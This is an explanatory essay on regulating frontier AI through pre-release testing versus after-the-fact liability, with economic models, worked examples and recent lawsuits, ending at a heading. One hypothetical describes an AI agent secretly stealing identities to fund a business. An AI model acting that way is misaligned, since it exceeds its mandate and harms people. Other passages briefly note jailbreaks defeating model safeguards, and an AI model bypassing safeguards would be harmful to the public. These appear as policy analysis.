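# Testing frontier AI before release or penalising harm afterwards: two regulatory models and their trade-offs

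## What do ex ante evaluation and ex post enforcement mean?

Ex ante evaluation and ex post enforcement are two ways for a government to deal with the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Ex ante evaluation means examining an AI model for danger before harm occurs, usually before its developer releases it. Ex post enforcement means that the state or an injured person acts after harm has occurred or the developer has broken a rule, through lawsuits, fines, orders and recalls. Neither approach is unique to AI. Medicines regulators demand evidence before a drug goes on sale, and courts make the seller of a faulty ladder pay after it injures someone.

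In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) classify licensing and compulsory testing before release as mainly preventive, and incident reporting and orders to take down content as mainly responsive. Tort liability, under which an injured person can sue for compensation, has elements of both, because the court acts after the injury but the prospect of paying gives a company a reason to be careful beforehand. The two models therefore differ in when the state acts, though both try to change what companies do before harm occurs.

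The argument is mostly about frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon or evading human control. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the precautions the paper proposes have to start before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. A model's knowledge of toxicology, for example, comes out of training rather than deliberate design, so somebody has to test for it.

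Three public bodies recur in this debate. CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It began as the AI Safety Institute and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the British science department, tests leading systems before and after launch. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

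### The life of a model

A company building a frontier model first trains it on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. A government can step in before training begins by requiring a licence or a notification. The EU has chosen notification, and the European Commission explains that developers must tell it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. Testing can also start during training. One of the moments the AI Security Institute lists as calling for a test is when a model in training overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

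Next, the company's own staff start to use the model, perhaps for months, to write code and run research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) concluded that governance of this internal deployment "appears absent", although in most of the more than 20 legal texts it covers, the word "deploy" could extend beyond public release. Regulators who consider only public release miss this stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that it matters even if every released product is safe, because companies use their strongest internal systems to speed up the building of the next ones, so internal choices determine what the public will get and how soon. Internal use is hard to regulate partly because there is no clear boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment". Whether the EU's AI Act applies to models that never leave the company is open to argument, but *Internal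 Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) identifies a clearer duty on developers of covered models to assess and reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, throughout the model's life, including before it reaches the market.

Release is the obvious point at which to check a model, and an approval gate would normally apply there. An approval gate is a rule under which a company may not release a model until an authority agrees. Release also comes in degrees. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range from unrestricted deployment, through deployment with added safeguards, to no deployment, and a regulator could in principle ask for any of these.

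After release the model keeps changing. The company gives it web search or other new tools, increases the amount of text it can handle at once, or lets customers train it further. The AI Security Institute treats each of these changes as grounds for a new test. It does the same for developments outside the company, since a third party may publish a better framework for turning models into agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) or a new way to get round safeguards. A test result can therefore become outdated even if the developer changes nothing, and a regulator that checks a model only once, before release, may have approved a system that differs from the one in use a few months later.

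Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page of NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, includes news of a US government assessment of that model. Nobody can collect the copies already downloaded, whatever such an assessment finds. A recall, an order to withdraw or restrict a model already in use, works quite well on a model that runs only on its developer's servers. If the weights are published, a recall can do little more than stop further distribution from the original source.

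### What an evaluation measures

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for instance whether it can find a flaw in software or guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections around the model work when someone tries to get a dangerous answer from it.

The British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), listed several ways to measure capability. Automated question sets give a broad but shallow picture. On 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of language models rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In agent evaluations, the model uses tools to carry out long tasks. Human uplift studies compare what people achieve with the model to what they achieve with existing tools such as an internet search. In red-teaming, experts probe a model by hand to test its safeguards as well as its capabilities.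 In the institute's early safeguard tests, basic prompting immediately broke the protections of the models it tried, and more elaborate techniques took a couple of hours.

Testing a model's safeguards and testing its underlying capabilities require different versions of the model. If a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, a tester can't find out what chemistry information it could provide without its safeguards. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

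DualChem, a recent benchmark that Scale AI built in partnership with the US centre, provides evidence about both capability and safeguards. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop reported that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. On capability, the models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. On safeguards, the models usually answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous.

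A law that requires "evaluation" has to specify whether a model is judged on its capabilities or its safeguards. A rule based on capabilities could block a model even if its safeguards are strong, while a rule based on safeguards would allow the release of a very capable model if its safeguards pass. The second rule works poorly for models with published weights, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

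### When, by whom, and with what consequence

People who argue about "testing AI" often disagree without noticing, because the phrase leaves open when the test happens, who runs it and what follows from the result.

The evaluator may be the developer itself (developer self-assessment), a private body independent of the developer (a third-party evaluator), or a public body with its own staff and methods (a regulator-run evaluation, if that body is a regulator). Real cases mix these arrangements. For DualChem, Scale wrote the questions and ran the models, the government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the analysis and the policy decisions belong to the government. Who designs a test, who runs it and who judges the outcome are therefore separate questions.

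Consequences range from none to a ban. The mildest result is only information, as with AISI, which in 2024 called itself a "secondary check", said it was not a regulator and took no responsibility for companies' release decisions. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says AISI's findings help companies make those decisions. The effect of information also depends on who receives it. AISI publishes a selection of its results, whereas the US centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not made the text public when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on it the following month. Stronger consequences are a delay while officials finish their work,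 a veto over release, a fine, or a recall.

Deciding whether to veto a model also requires stronger scientific evidence than providing information about it. In 2024 AISI said its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'". An authority that approves models has to make some judgement of that sort, or at least say which dangers it will tolerate.

Five common arrangements answer the questions of timing, tester and consequence as follows:

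- Under voluntary testing, a government body examines a model before or after release because the developer has agreed to it, and the result is information.
- Under mandatory testing without a veto, the developer must give a public body access to the model, usually before release, but may go ahead whatever the tests show.
- Under approval, an authority examines the model or the developer's evidence before release and can say no.
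- Under a disclosure law with fines, the developer tests its own model and reports on it, and the state steps in later to punish missing or false reports.
- Under tort liability, no official need ever test the model, and a court orders the developer to pay damages after someone has suffered harm.

Readers therefore learn very little about a proposal from the term "pre-deployment testing", because it covers all of the first three arrangements. A company that welcomes voluntary testing may still fight hard against an approval requirement.

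### The stage a rule targets and the stage of the check

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) separates rule timing, the stage of a model's life that a rule governs, from scrutiny timing, the stage at which someone examines whether the company complied. It uses three stages: ex-ante (before training), ex-interim (after training but before deployment) and ex-post (after deployment). This definition of "ex-ante" is narrower than the usual one. Most writers on AI policy, including Curl and Rozenshtein, would call a test just before release ex ante. That wider sense is more convenient for frontier models, since most of the argument concerns models that already exist.

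The running example is a bank that trains an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. A regulator could forbid the bank to use certain personal data (an input rule), require the finished algorithm to pass a stress test (a model rule), or penalise the bank if too many loans go bad (an outcome rule). In symbols, let *f* be the finished model, *τ* the training data and *θ* the state of the world once the model is in use. An input rule requires *f* to belong to a set *F*₀ that the regulator fixed before seeing any data. A model rule requires *f* to belong to a set *F*(*τ*), which can take the training data into account. An outcome rule requires the results *g*(*f*, *θ*) to fall within an acceptable range. Only the outcome rule depends on *θ*, which the bank does not control, so the bank could be penalised for a sensible lending policy because of a recession or escape a penalty for a reckless one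 because of a boom. Likewise, two AI companies might release equally dangerous models, and a competent terrorist might happen to use only one of them.

The check can come later than the stage that the rule governs, but never earlier. Applied to frontier AI, the scheme of Gillis and colleagues looks like this:

| What the rule governs | Check before training | Check between training and release | Check after release |
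|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and permission to train | Licence to train | Audit of training data before launch | Audit of training data after an incident |
| The finished model | Impossible | Approval gate | Evaluation of a model on the market; negligence suit |
| Outcomes in use | Impossible | Impossible | Strict liability for injuries |

Tort law appears twice because it has two forms. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was, and so becomes in effect an insurer. Under negligence, the court looks back and decides whether the developer took reasonable care. Discrimination law already looks back in this way. If an employer's screening tool picks men more often than women, the disparity triggers the case, but the outcome then depends largely on whether the employer had a business justification for the tool when it adopted it.

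A regulator can save money by examining models only after bad outcomes appear. Suppose that examining one finished model costs *c*, that watching outcomes costs *w* per company, and that a share *p* of companies produce bad outcomes. Examining every model before release costs *c* per company. Watching outcomes and examining only the bad cases costs *w* + *pc*, which is cheaper whenever *w* is less than (1 − *p*)*c*. This follows from the cost assumptions that Gillis and colleagues make, and it may be good advice for loans. But the calculation leaves out the harm that occurs before a model is examined. Gillis and colleagues warn that the approach is poorly suited to cases where a regulator must intervene at once to prevent widespread damage.

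A regulator can also evaluate a model after release without waiting for it to cause harm. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's summary, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce it and, where necessary, request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This differs from pre-release approval because the company needs no permission to launch, and from a lawsuit because no victim has to come forward and no one has to prove that the model caused an injury. The evaluation can still prevent harm, but only if the regulator finds the danger before someone exploits it and the model is still somewhere that an order can reach.

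## When is checking beforehand better than punishing afterwards?

Economists usually treat this as a question about incentives. If a company expects to pay for all the harm it causes, it has good reason to be careful, and the government may not need to inspect anything. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, worked out when that expectation is enough. The model covers accidents in general, from falling trees to toxic waste, but fits frontier AI fairly well.

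### Shavell's model

Suppose that a company spends *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes harm *H*. Society bears the cost of the care as well as the harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

In other words, the company should keep spending until another dollar of care reduces the expected harm by only a dollar. But a company that faces liability does a different sum. It pays only if a court makes it pay, which happens with probability *q*, and it cannot pay more than *A*, the assets that a court can reach. It therefore minimises

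*x* + *p*(*x*)·*q*·min(*H*, *A*)

where min(*H*, *A*) means whichever of *H* and *A* is smaller. If *q* is 1 and *A* is at least as large as *H*, the company's sum is the same as society's, and it takes the right amount of care without any regulator. If *q* is below 1 or *A* is below *H*, it takes too little.

The regulator in the model can order companies to take care regardless of their assets, but it does not know how much harm each one could do, so it sets a single standard based on the average. This makes companies that pose little danger spend too much on precautions and lets the most dangerous ones spend too little. The standard works better the more alike the companies are in the harm they could do.

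*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), the working-paper version, gives a numerical example in which modest changes in parties' assets and their chance of facing a lawsuit reverse which approach works better. Each party could cause harm of between $10,000 and $100,000. Liability alone did better than the best uniform standard when parties had assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of facing a lawsuit, and also at $70,000 and 65%. At $60,000 and 50%, the standard did better, even though the parties could still have paid for the average accident in full.

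### Who knows, who pays, who gets sued

Shavell (1983) argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that four factors determine whether liability or regulation is better: whether the company or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. If someone chops down a tree in the back garden and it hits the neighbour's garage, all four favour liability. The owner knows the tree better than any official, can probably pay for the garage, and can hardly deny having done it, and a permit system for felling trees would cost more to run than occasional lawsuits. For frontier AI, some of the factors favour liability and others favour regulation.

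Developers know their own models better than officials do, which mostly favours liability. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds that liability doesn't require society to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is. A developer that thinks the risk is serious can take precautions, and one that underestimates it will have to pay damages later if harm occurs. A regulator has to decide how serious the risk is before it can write a rule.

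But a developer may know its model well and still misjudge the danger. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, compare this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Under liability alone, the companies that release models most eagerly may be the ones that most underestimate the risk. If a developer wrongly believes that *p*(*x*) is close to zero, the threat of a lawsuit won't make it much more careful, however rich it is. In an extension of his model, Shavell assumes that the regulator knows something about the risk that the companies don't. Regulation then does better if the true risk is much larger than the companies think. Governments may well have such knowledge about weapons or about what hostile states are trying to do.

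Ignorance may also be less of a problem for an AI regulator than it is in Shavell's theory. Shavell's regulator sets one standard for everybody because it can't examine each party. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an AI regulator could test every one of them. Testing would help it find out how much harm a particular model could do, and so reduce the ignorance that makes regulation perform badly in the theory, though how much depends on how reliable the tests are.

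The chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit is a reason to prefer regulation. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Some harms, such as interference in an election, leave no individual with an injury that a court would recognise. The value of *q* will vary widely between harms. It might be high for a computer worm that escapes from a developer's own laboratory and close to zero for many small frauds.

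Liability usually costs less to administer than testing before release, because courts act only after something goes wrong. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI, since there are few models to test. The larger drawback of testing is probably that it delays safe and useful products.

### Companies that cannot pay

The remaining factor, ability to pay, matters most for catastrophes. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability. Raising damages beyond what defendants own therefore doesn't change their behaviour, and they take too little care and engage in too much of the risky activity. An electricity company might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in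 damage because it has only $100 million to lose.

Suppose an AI developer could cut the yearly chance of a $1,000bn disaster from 1% to 0.5% by spending $2bn a year on extra care. (All figures are illustrative.) The expected harm would fall by 0.5% of $1,000bn, or $5bn a year, so society would gain $3bn after paying for the care. But if the developer has $100bn of assets that claimants could reach, and a 50% chance of having to pay if the disaster happens, its own expected saving is only 0.5% × 0.5 × $100bn, or $0.25bn a year, so it will not spend the $2bn. The table shows how this result changes with the developer's assets and its chance of having to pay.

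| Reachable assets | Chance of having to pay | Developer's expected saving | Does it spend the $2bn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | 50% | $0.25bn | No |
| $100bn | 100% | $0.5bn | No |
| $800bn | 50% | $2bn | Breaks even |
| $1,000bn | 50% | $2.5bn | Yes |
| $1,000bn | 30% | $1.5bn | No |

Even if the $100bn company were certain to lose in court, it would save only $0.5bn, so a perfect court system would not fix the problem. Great wealth is not enough either if the company will probably escape paying.

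These figures assume strict liability. Shavell shows that a negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability altogether. If a court were certain to accept the $2bn of care as enough, spending it would remove the whole 1% risk of having to pay, instead of half of it. The developer would then break even with $400bn of assets instead of $800bn, so a company with $100bn would still not spend the money.

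A court may be able to recover far less from an AI developer than its stock market value, so the rows with $1,000bn of assets may not be realistic even for the developers now valued at more than that. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years. A court can seize cash, buildings and computers, or the proceeds from selling the business, but lenders with a claim on the data centres may be paid first, and a company whose model had just caused a $1,000bn disaster would be worth far less than the day before. Shareholders do not have to make up the difference, because limited liability means they can lose only what they invested. *The Domain of Torts* cites the legal scholars Hansmann and Kraakman for the point that limits on liability encourage firms to push risks on to other people. A developer might also run a dangerous project through a subsidiary that owns very little.

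On the other hand, deterrence depends on what the owners stand to lose, which can be much more than the victims collect. If a disaster destroyed a $1 trillion company, its shareholders would lose $1 trillion even if the victims received only $50bn. High valuations therefore probably make the largest developers more careful than a start-up would be, at least about disasters that people could trace back to them. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a disaster, perhaps a severe pandemic, would cause $10 trillion of harm. Cutting its yearly chance from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $50bn to society, but at most $5bn to a $1 trillion company, even if the disaster were certain to destroy the company.

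Voluntary insurance is unlikely to solve this problem, because a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. Shavell calculates that if the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise have fallen on somebody else. A government could make insurance compulsory, or require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. According to Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2004), compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives if the insurer can observe how careful the company is, and weakens them if it can't. An insurer of frontier models would therefore need to judge their safety, so the problem of evaluation would remain, with a private company doing the evaluating.

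### Why use both?

If liability and regulation fail for different reasons, combining them seems natural. Economists had tended to treat them as substitutes and recommend whichever was cheaper. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argue that they can be complements because, bankruptcy aside, a company often doesn't know how much care a court will later demand.

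In the working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) model a company that is unsure what standard of care a court will apply. Let *R*(*x*) be the chance that the court's standard is higher than *x*, the care the company took. The company minimises the cost of its care plus the expected harm multiplied by *R*(*x*). More care reduces both the harm and the chance of being found negligent. If courts are fairly predictable, a little extra care greatly reduces legal risk, so companies may take more care than society needs. If courts are very unpredictable, extra care hardly changes the likely verdict, and companies take too little. Kolstad and colleagues give car accidents as an example of the predictable case and genetic engineering as an example of the unpredictable one. Frontier AI is surely closer to genetic engineering, since in 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any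 case law on the developers of general-purpose models.

A minimum safety standard helps because the company knows that no court will accept less. It can no longer gamble on being held to a lower standard, so it takes more care. In the model, it takes more care than the legal minimum requires, so the regulator should set the minimum below the level of care it wants. If companies were already too cautious, though, even a low minimum would make matters worse.

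Shavell also finds that the regulatory standard should be lower when liability also applies. In the numerical example, the best standard was about $86 of care per party under regulation alone. With liability added, assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, it fell to $70, because liability already led most parties to spend more than that. For AI, this suggests that a compulsory evaluation could concentrate on the dangers for which liability is weakest, rather than cover everything that could go wrong.

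Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, was not convinced by either argument. Schmitz points out that regulation alone could produce the ideal level of care in Kolstad and colleagues' model, which leaves no reason to have liability. Shavell's result depends on courts repeatedly making the same mistake. If half of all injurers escape, a court could double the damages for those it catches. If courts do this and every company has the same wealth, combining liability with regulation gains nothing.

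But Schmitz shows that combining a minimum standard with liability can be best when companies differ in wealth and enough of them are poor. The standard constrains the poor companies, while liability pushes the rich ones to do more. This seems to be the better argument for frontier AI, where a trillion-dollar company may compete with a start-up that has little beyond its staff and a rented data centre. Doubling the damages also stops working once the award exceeds the company's assets. At *q* = 50%, a developer with $100bn of reachable assets has the right incentive for harms up to $50bn but too weak an incentive for larger ones.

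Regulation can also help developers. Strict liability may discourage useful work, as van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge, because a developer pays for the harm it causes but receives only part of the benefit its models bring to others. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that society may then gain from finding out in advance how risky firms are, setting safety standards accordingly, and reducing or removing liability for firms that comply. Passing a test before release would give a careful company some protection against lawsuits, though the company might then stop working on safety.

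### What is an approval gate worth?

An approval gate can stop a dangerous model however little money its developer has. It can also stop a safe one, and it delays all of them. A rough formula for the gain per model is

gain = *πsL*(1 − *r*) − (1 − *π*)*fC* − *T*

where

- *π* is the chance that the model is dangerous;
- *s* is the share of dangerous models that the test detects;
- *L* is the loss that a dangerous model would cause if released;
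- *r* is the share of that loss that a recall could still prevent;
- *f* is the share of safe models that the test wrongly flags;
- *C* is the cost of blocking a safe model; and
- *T* is the cost of testing and delay, which applies to every model.

The formula takes the harm that a check before release prevents but a recall would not have prevented, then subtracts the losses from false alarms and the cost of testing.

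Again for illustration, take *π* = 2%, *s* = 70%, *L* = $200bn, *r* = 0, *f* = 10%, *C* = $5bn and *T* = $1bn. The gate prevents an expected $2.8bn of harm. False alarms cost about $0.5bn and testing costs $1bn, so the net gain is about $1.3bn per model. The gate would cost more than it saves if the test caught fewer than about 37% of dangerous models. It would also do so if a recall could prevent half of the loss, because the expected benefit would fall to $1.4bn, against costs of about $1.5bn.

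The quality of the test matters less when the possible loss is very large. With *L* at $1,000bn and the other figures unchanged, a test that catches only 8% of dangerous models is worth having, provided that nobody takes a pass as proof of safety. With *L* at $100bn, testing costs slightly more than it saves even if it catches 70% of them. A government could therefore have good reason to require approval for models that might help cause a pandemic, but no reason to require it for models that might, at worst, disrupt a few companies.

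The value of *r* is close to zero for a model with published weights. It could be high for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but only if someone notices the danger in time. A regulator that keeps testing models after release will notice dangers sooner, which raises *r* and makes an approval gate less necessary. Adding the full benefit of continued testing to the full benefit of a gate would therefore overstate the total.

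Liability lowers *π*, since a company that fears a lawsuit should bring fewer dangerous models to the gate. If liability cut *π* from 2% to 1%, the gate would go from a gain of $1.3bn to a loss of about $0.1bn. A gate is therefore most useful where liability is weak. The formula leaves out one benefit of the gate, which is that developers who expect a test may build safer models.

### Should a government wait until it knows more?

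Because nobody knows the true value of *π*, there is a serious argument for waiting. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) write in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that "technology first, then regulation" has been the received wisdom in Western policy, with nuclear technology and human cloning among the few exceptions. Prevention requires someone to predict the harm, and the prediction may be wrong or the rule too broad. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that responding to harms as they appear lets society learn from them and adjust its policy.

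Economists use the term option value for the benefit of keeping a decision open until more information arrives. Suppose the 2% figure for *π* is the average of two equally likely rates of dangerous models, 0.2% and 3.8%. With the other figures as before, the gate loses about $1.2bn per model at the low rate and gains about $3.8bn at the high rate. A government that knew the rate would build the gate only if it were high, and would gain about $1.9bn per model on average, compared with $1.3bn for a government that builds the gate without knowing.

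Suppose that a gate, once built, is permanent, and that a single release without one would reveal the true rate. Waiting would cost $1.3bn for that one model and bring in an extra $0.6bn for every model afterwards, so it would pay for itself by the third later model. This is a good argument for waiting, but only if both assumptions hold. If the government can repeal the gate, it can build it now, learn from the test results, and remove it if the models turn out to be safe. Waiting makes sense only if regulation is hard to undo or if people learn much more from using a model than from testing it. Either condition could hold, since agencies rarely close voluntarily and millions of users will find things that a small team of testers misses.

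The assumption about learning is much too optimistic for rare disasters, because the most informative observation is a disaster itself. Even at the high rate of 3.8%, ten releases would pass without a dangerous model about two-thirds of the time. Suppose a government began by thinking the two rates equally likely, and then saw ten harmless releases. It would have run the risk ten times, but should lower its estimate of the chance of the high rate only from 50% to about 41%.

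Option value can also favour delaying the release instead of the rule. A government that holds a model back for three months can still allow it later, though people lose three months of its benefits. It can't get back weights that people have already downloaded, and a court can't compensate someone who has died. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient when compensation is only partial, as it is after a death or serious injury, and that the best policy may combine it with safety standards. Curl and Rozenshtein accept that prevention may also be essential for fast-moving harms. They note that victims are the first to suffer from waiting, and then have to seek compensation through courts that may be slow and expensive.

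Punishing afterwards is usually the better policy for harms that are common, small and easy to trace, such as bad tax advice from a chatbot. A few months of complaints will show how frequent the problem is, and compensation can repair most of the damage.

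## How well do liability and penalties work on AI developers?

American courts can hear claims against AI developers without a new statute, because tort law already requires everyone, including companies that train models, to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Liability can therefore apply before a legislature agrees on what to regulate.

Weil argues that liability should be the main policy, not a stopgap. It works without prior agreement about the size of the risk, and it makes use of what developers know. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of. If it only has to follow a rule, it has little reason to do more than the rule requires. Damages also grow with the harm, so a more dangerous model costs its developer more without anyone having to classify it as dangerous. The incentive lasts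 as long as the model is in use, whereas a company that has already won approval has less reason to keep spending on safety.

The argument for liability is strongest for harm to strangers. An unhappy customer can switch to a competitor, but if an AI agent empties someone's bank account, that person may never have been a customer of the company that built it. The argument depends, though, on whether injured people can win their cases.

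### A claim, step by step

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury led to losses a court can compensate. Parents would have to prove all of this if they sued because their child died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, and so would a city's residents if they sued because a terrorist used a model to make a nerve agent.

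The parents can probably show duty easily, since a company owes one to anybody its activities foreseeably put at risk. The residents have to show that the terrorist's crime was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to let a third party's misuse cut off liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies have themselves acknowledged that criminals might misuse their models, so they would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society, and states may disagree about AI in the same way.

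A court deciding whether the developer breached its duty will look at what other companies do. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and if they all use similar safeguards with the same weakness, each can cite the others' practice in its defence. Weil also expects courts to ask narrow questions. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the journey was worth the risk. With AI, it would probably ask whether the developer used established safety techniques, not whether it should have built such a capable model at all. The parents can still argue a breach on these terms by pointing to a specific omission, such as a failure to end conversations about suicide. The residents need to name a precaution that would have stopped a determined attacker, and there may not be one.

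Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence law can discourage companies from looking for dangers, because a memo that records a risk may later help a claimant.

Strict liability would remove the need to prove a breach. Courts already apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, but they are reluctant to add others. They also usually don't apply it to a dangerous object that has left its maker's control, which would be a serious gap for models with published weights. Weil helped to design a narrower solution, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and it secretly steals people's identities to raise money. Under the bill, the victims could recover from the developer if the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model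 intended or could have foreseen it.

Causation is hard to prove in both cases. The parents may have the chat logs, but the company can argue that the child was already ill. The residents may have no logs. Somebody has to discover that the terrorist used AI, identify the model, and show that the attack would have failed without it. If the terrorist ran a downloaded model on a private computer, its developer has no record of the conversation. Even if investigators recover the conversation, the developer can argue that a rival's model would have given the same help.

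The last step is recovering damages. A large company can easily compensate one family, but compensating a whole city could bankrupt it. Judges also sometimes limit liability for "enormous" or "indeterminate" losses because they consider full liability unfair. The residents could therefore prove every other part of their case and still recover only a fraction of what they lost.

### What the chatbot lawsuits have achieved

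The best-known individual case never reached a verdict. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The federal court in Florida then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also settled related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026).

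IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that, before the settlement, Character.AI had failed to defeat some of the allegations on free-speech grounds. That failure is useful to later claimants, but a settlement sets no precedent, so other developers learned that such a claim can cost money but not what precautions would defeat one. Van der Merwe and colleagues had predicted this difficulty because most viable tort claims settle before judgment. Even with a settlement, the Garcia case took about 15 months, a long time in a field where companies release new models every few weeks.

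OpenAI now faces many similar claims. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the claimant alleges both negligence and strict product liability, for defective design and failure to warn. It makes sense to plead both because van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. If judges now decide that a chatbot is a product, claimants will find it easier to prove fault, though how much easier depends on the state.

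Claims by people who never used the chatbot are a better guide to how a misuse case might go. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that seven families of people killed in a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada had sued OpenAI over the killer's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI has asked a federal court to throw out a separate claim over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting. A developer would raise the same objections after a terrorist attack. They may be more convincing in the shooting case, because companies test whether their models help with chemical weapons but can hardly test for each user's plans.

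State governments have also sued, which they can do without an injured person willing to bring a case. Florida was the first, in June 2026. Its complaint names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally and, according to PPC Land (2026), seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Most of these cases concern children, dangerous advice and deceptive marketing, where the harm is common enough for a state to document.

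### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a question American judges are still working out. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write it into national law. People harmed by a defective product, or their heirs, can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or loss of personal data.

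The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either point once the claimant has shown it is likely. The company then has to rebut the presumption. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after sale from software updates under its control, which suits AI models because they change often.

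This will help the parents much more than the residents of the poisoned city. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the residents would still have to show that a model manipulated by a skilled attacker was defective. Developers can also argue that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, unless the member state has removed that defence. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product, and developers may try to extend this to a chatbot's answers.

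In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who have to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive, such as those by businesses for their own losses, therefore still depend on the national laws of the 27 EU countries.

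### Making developers pay for near misses

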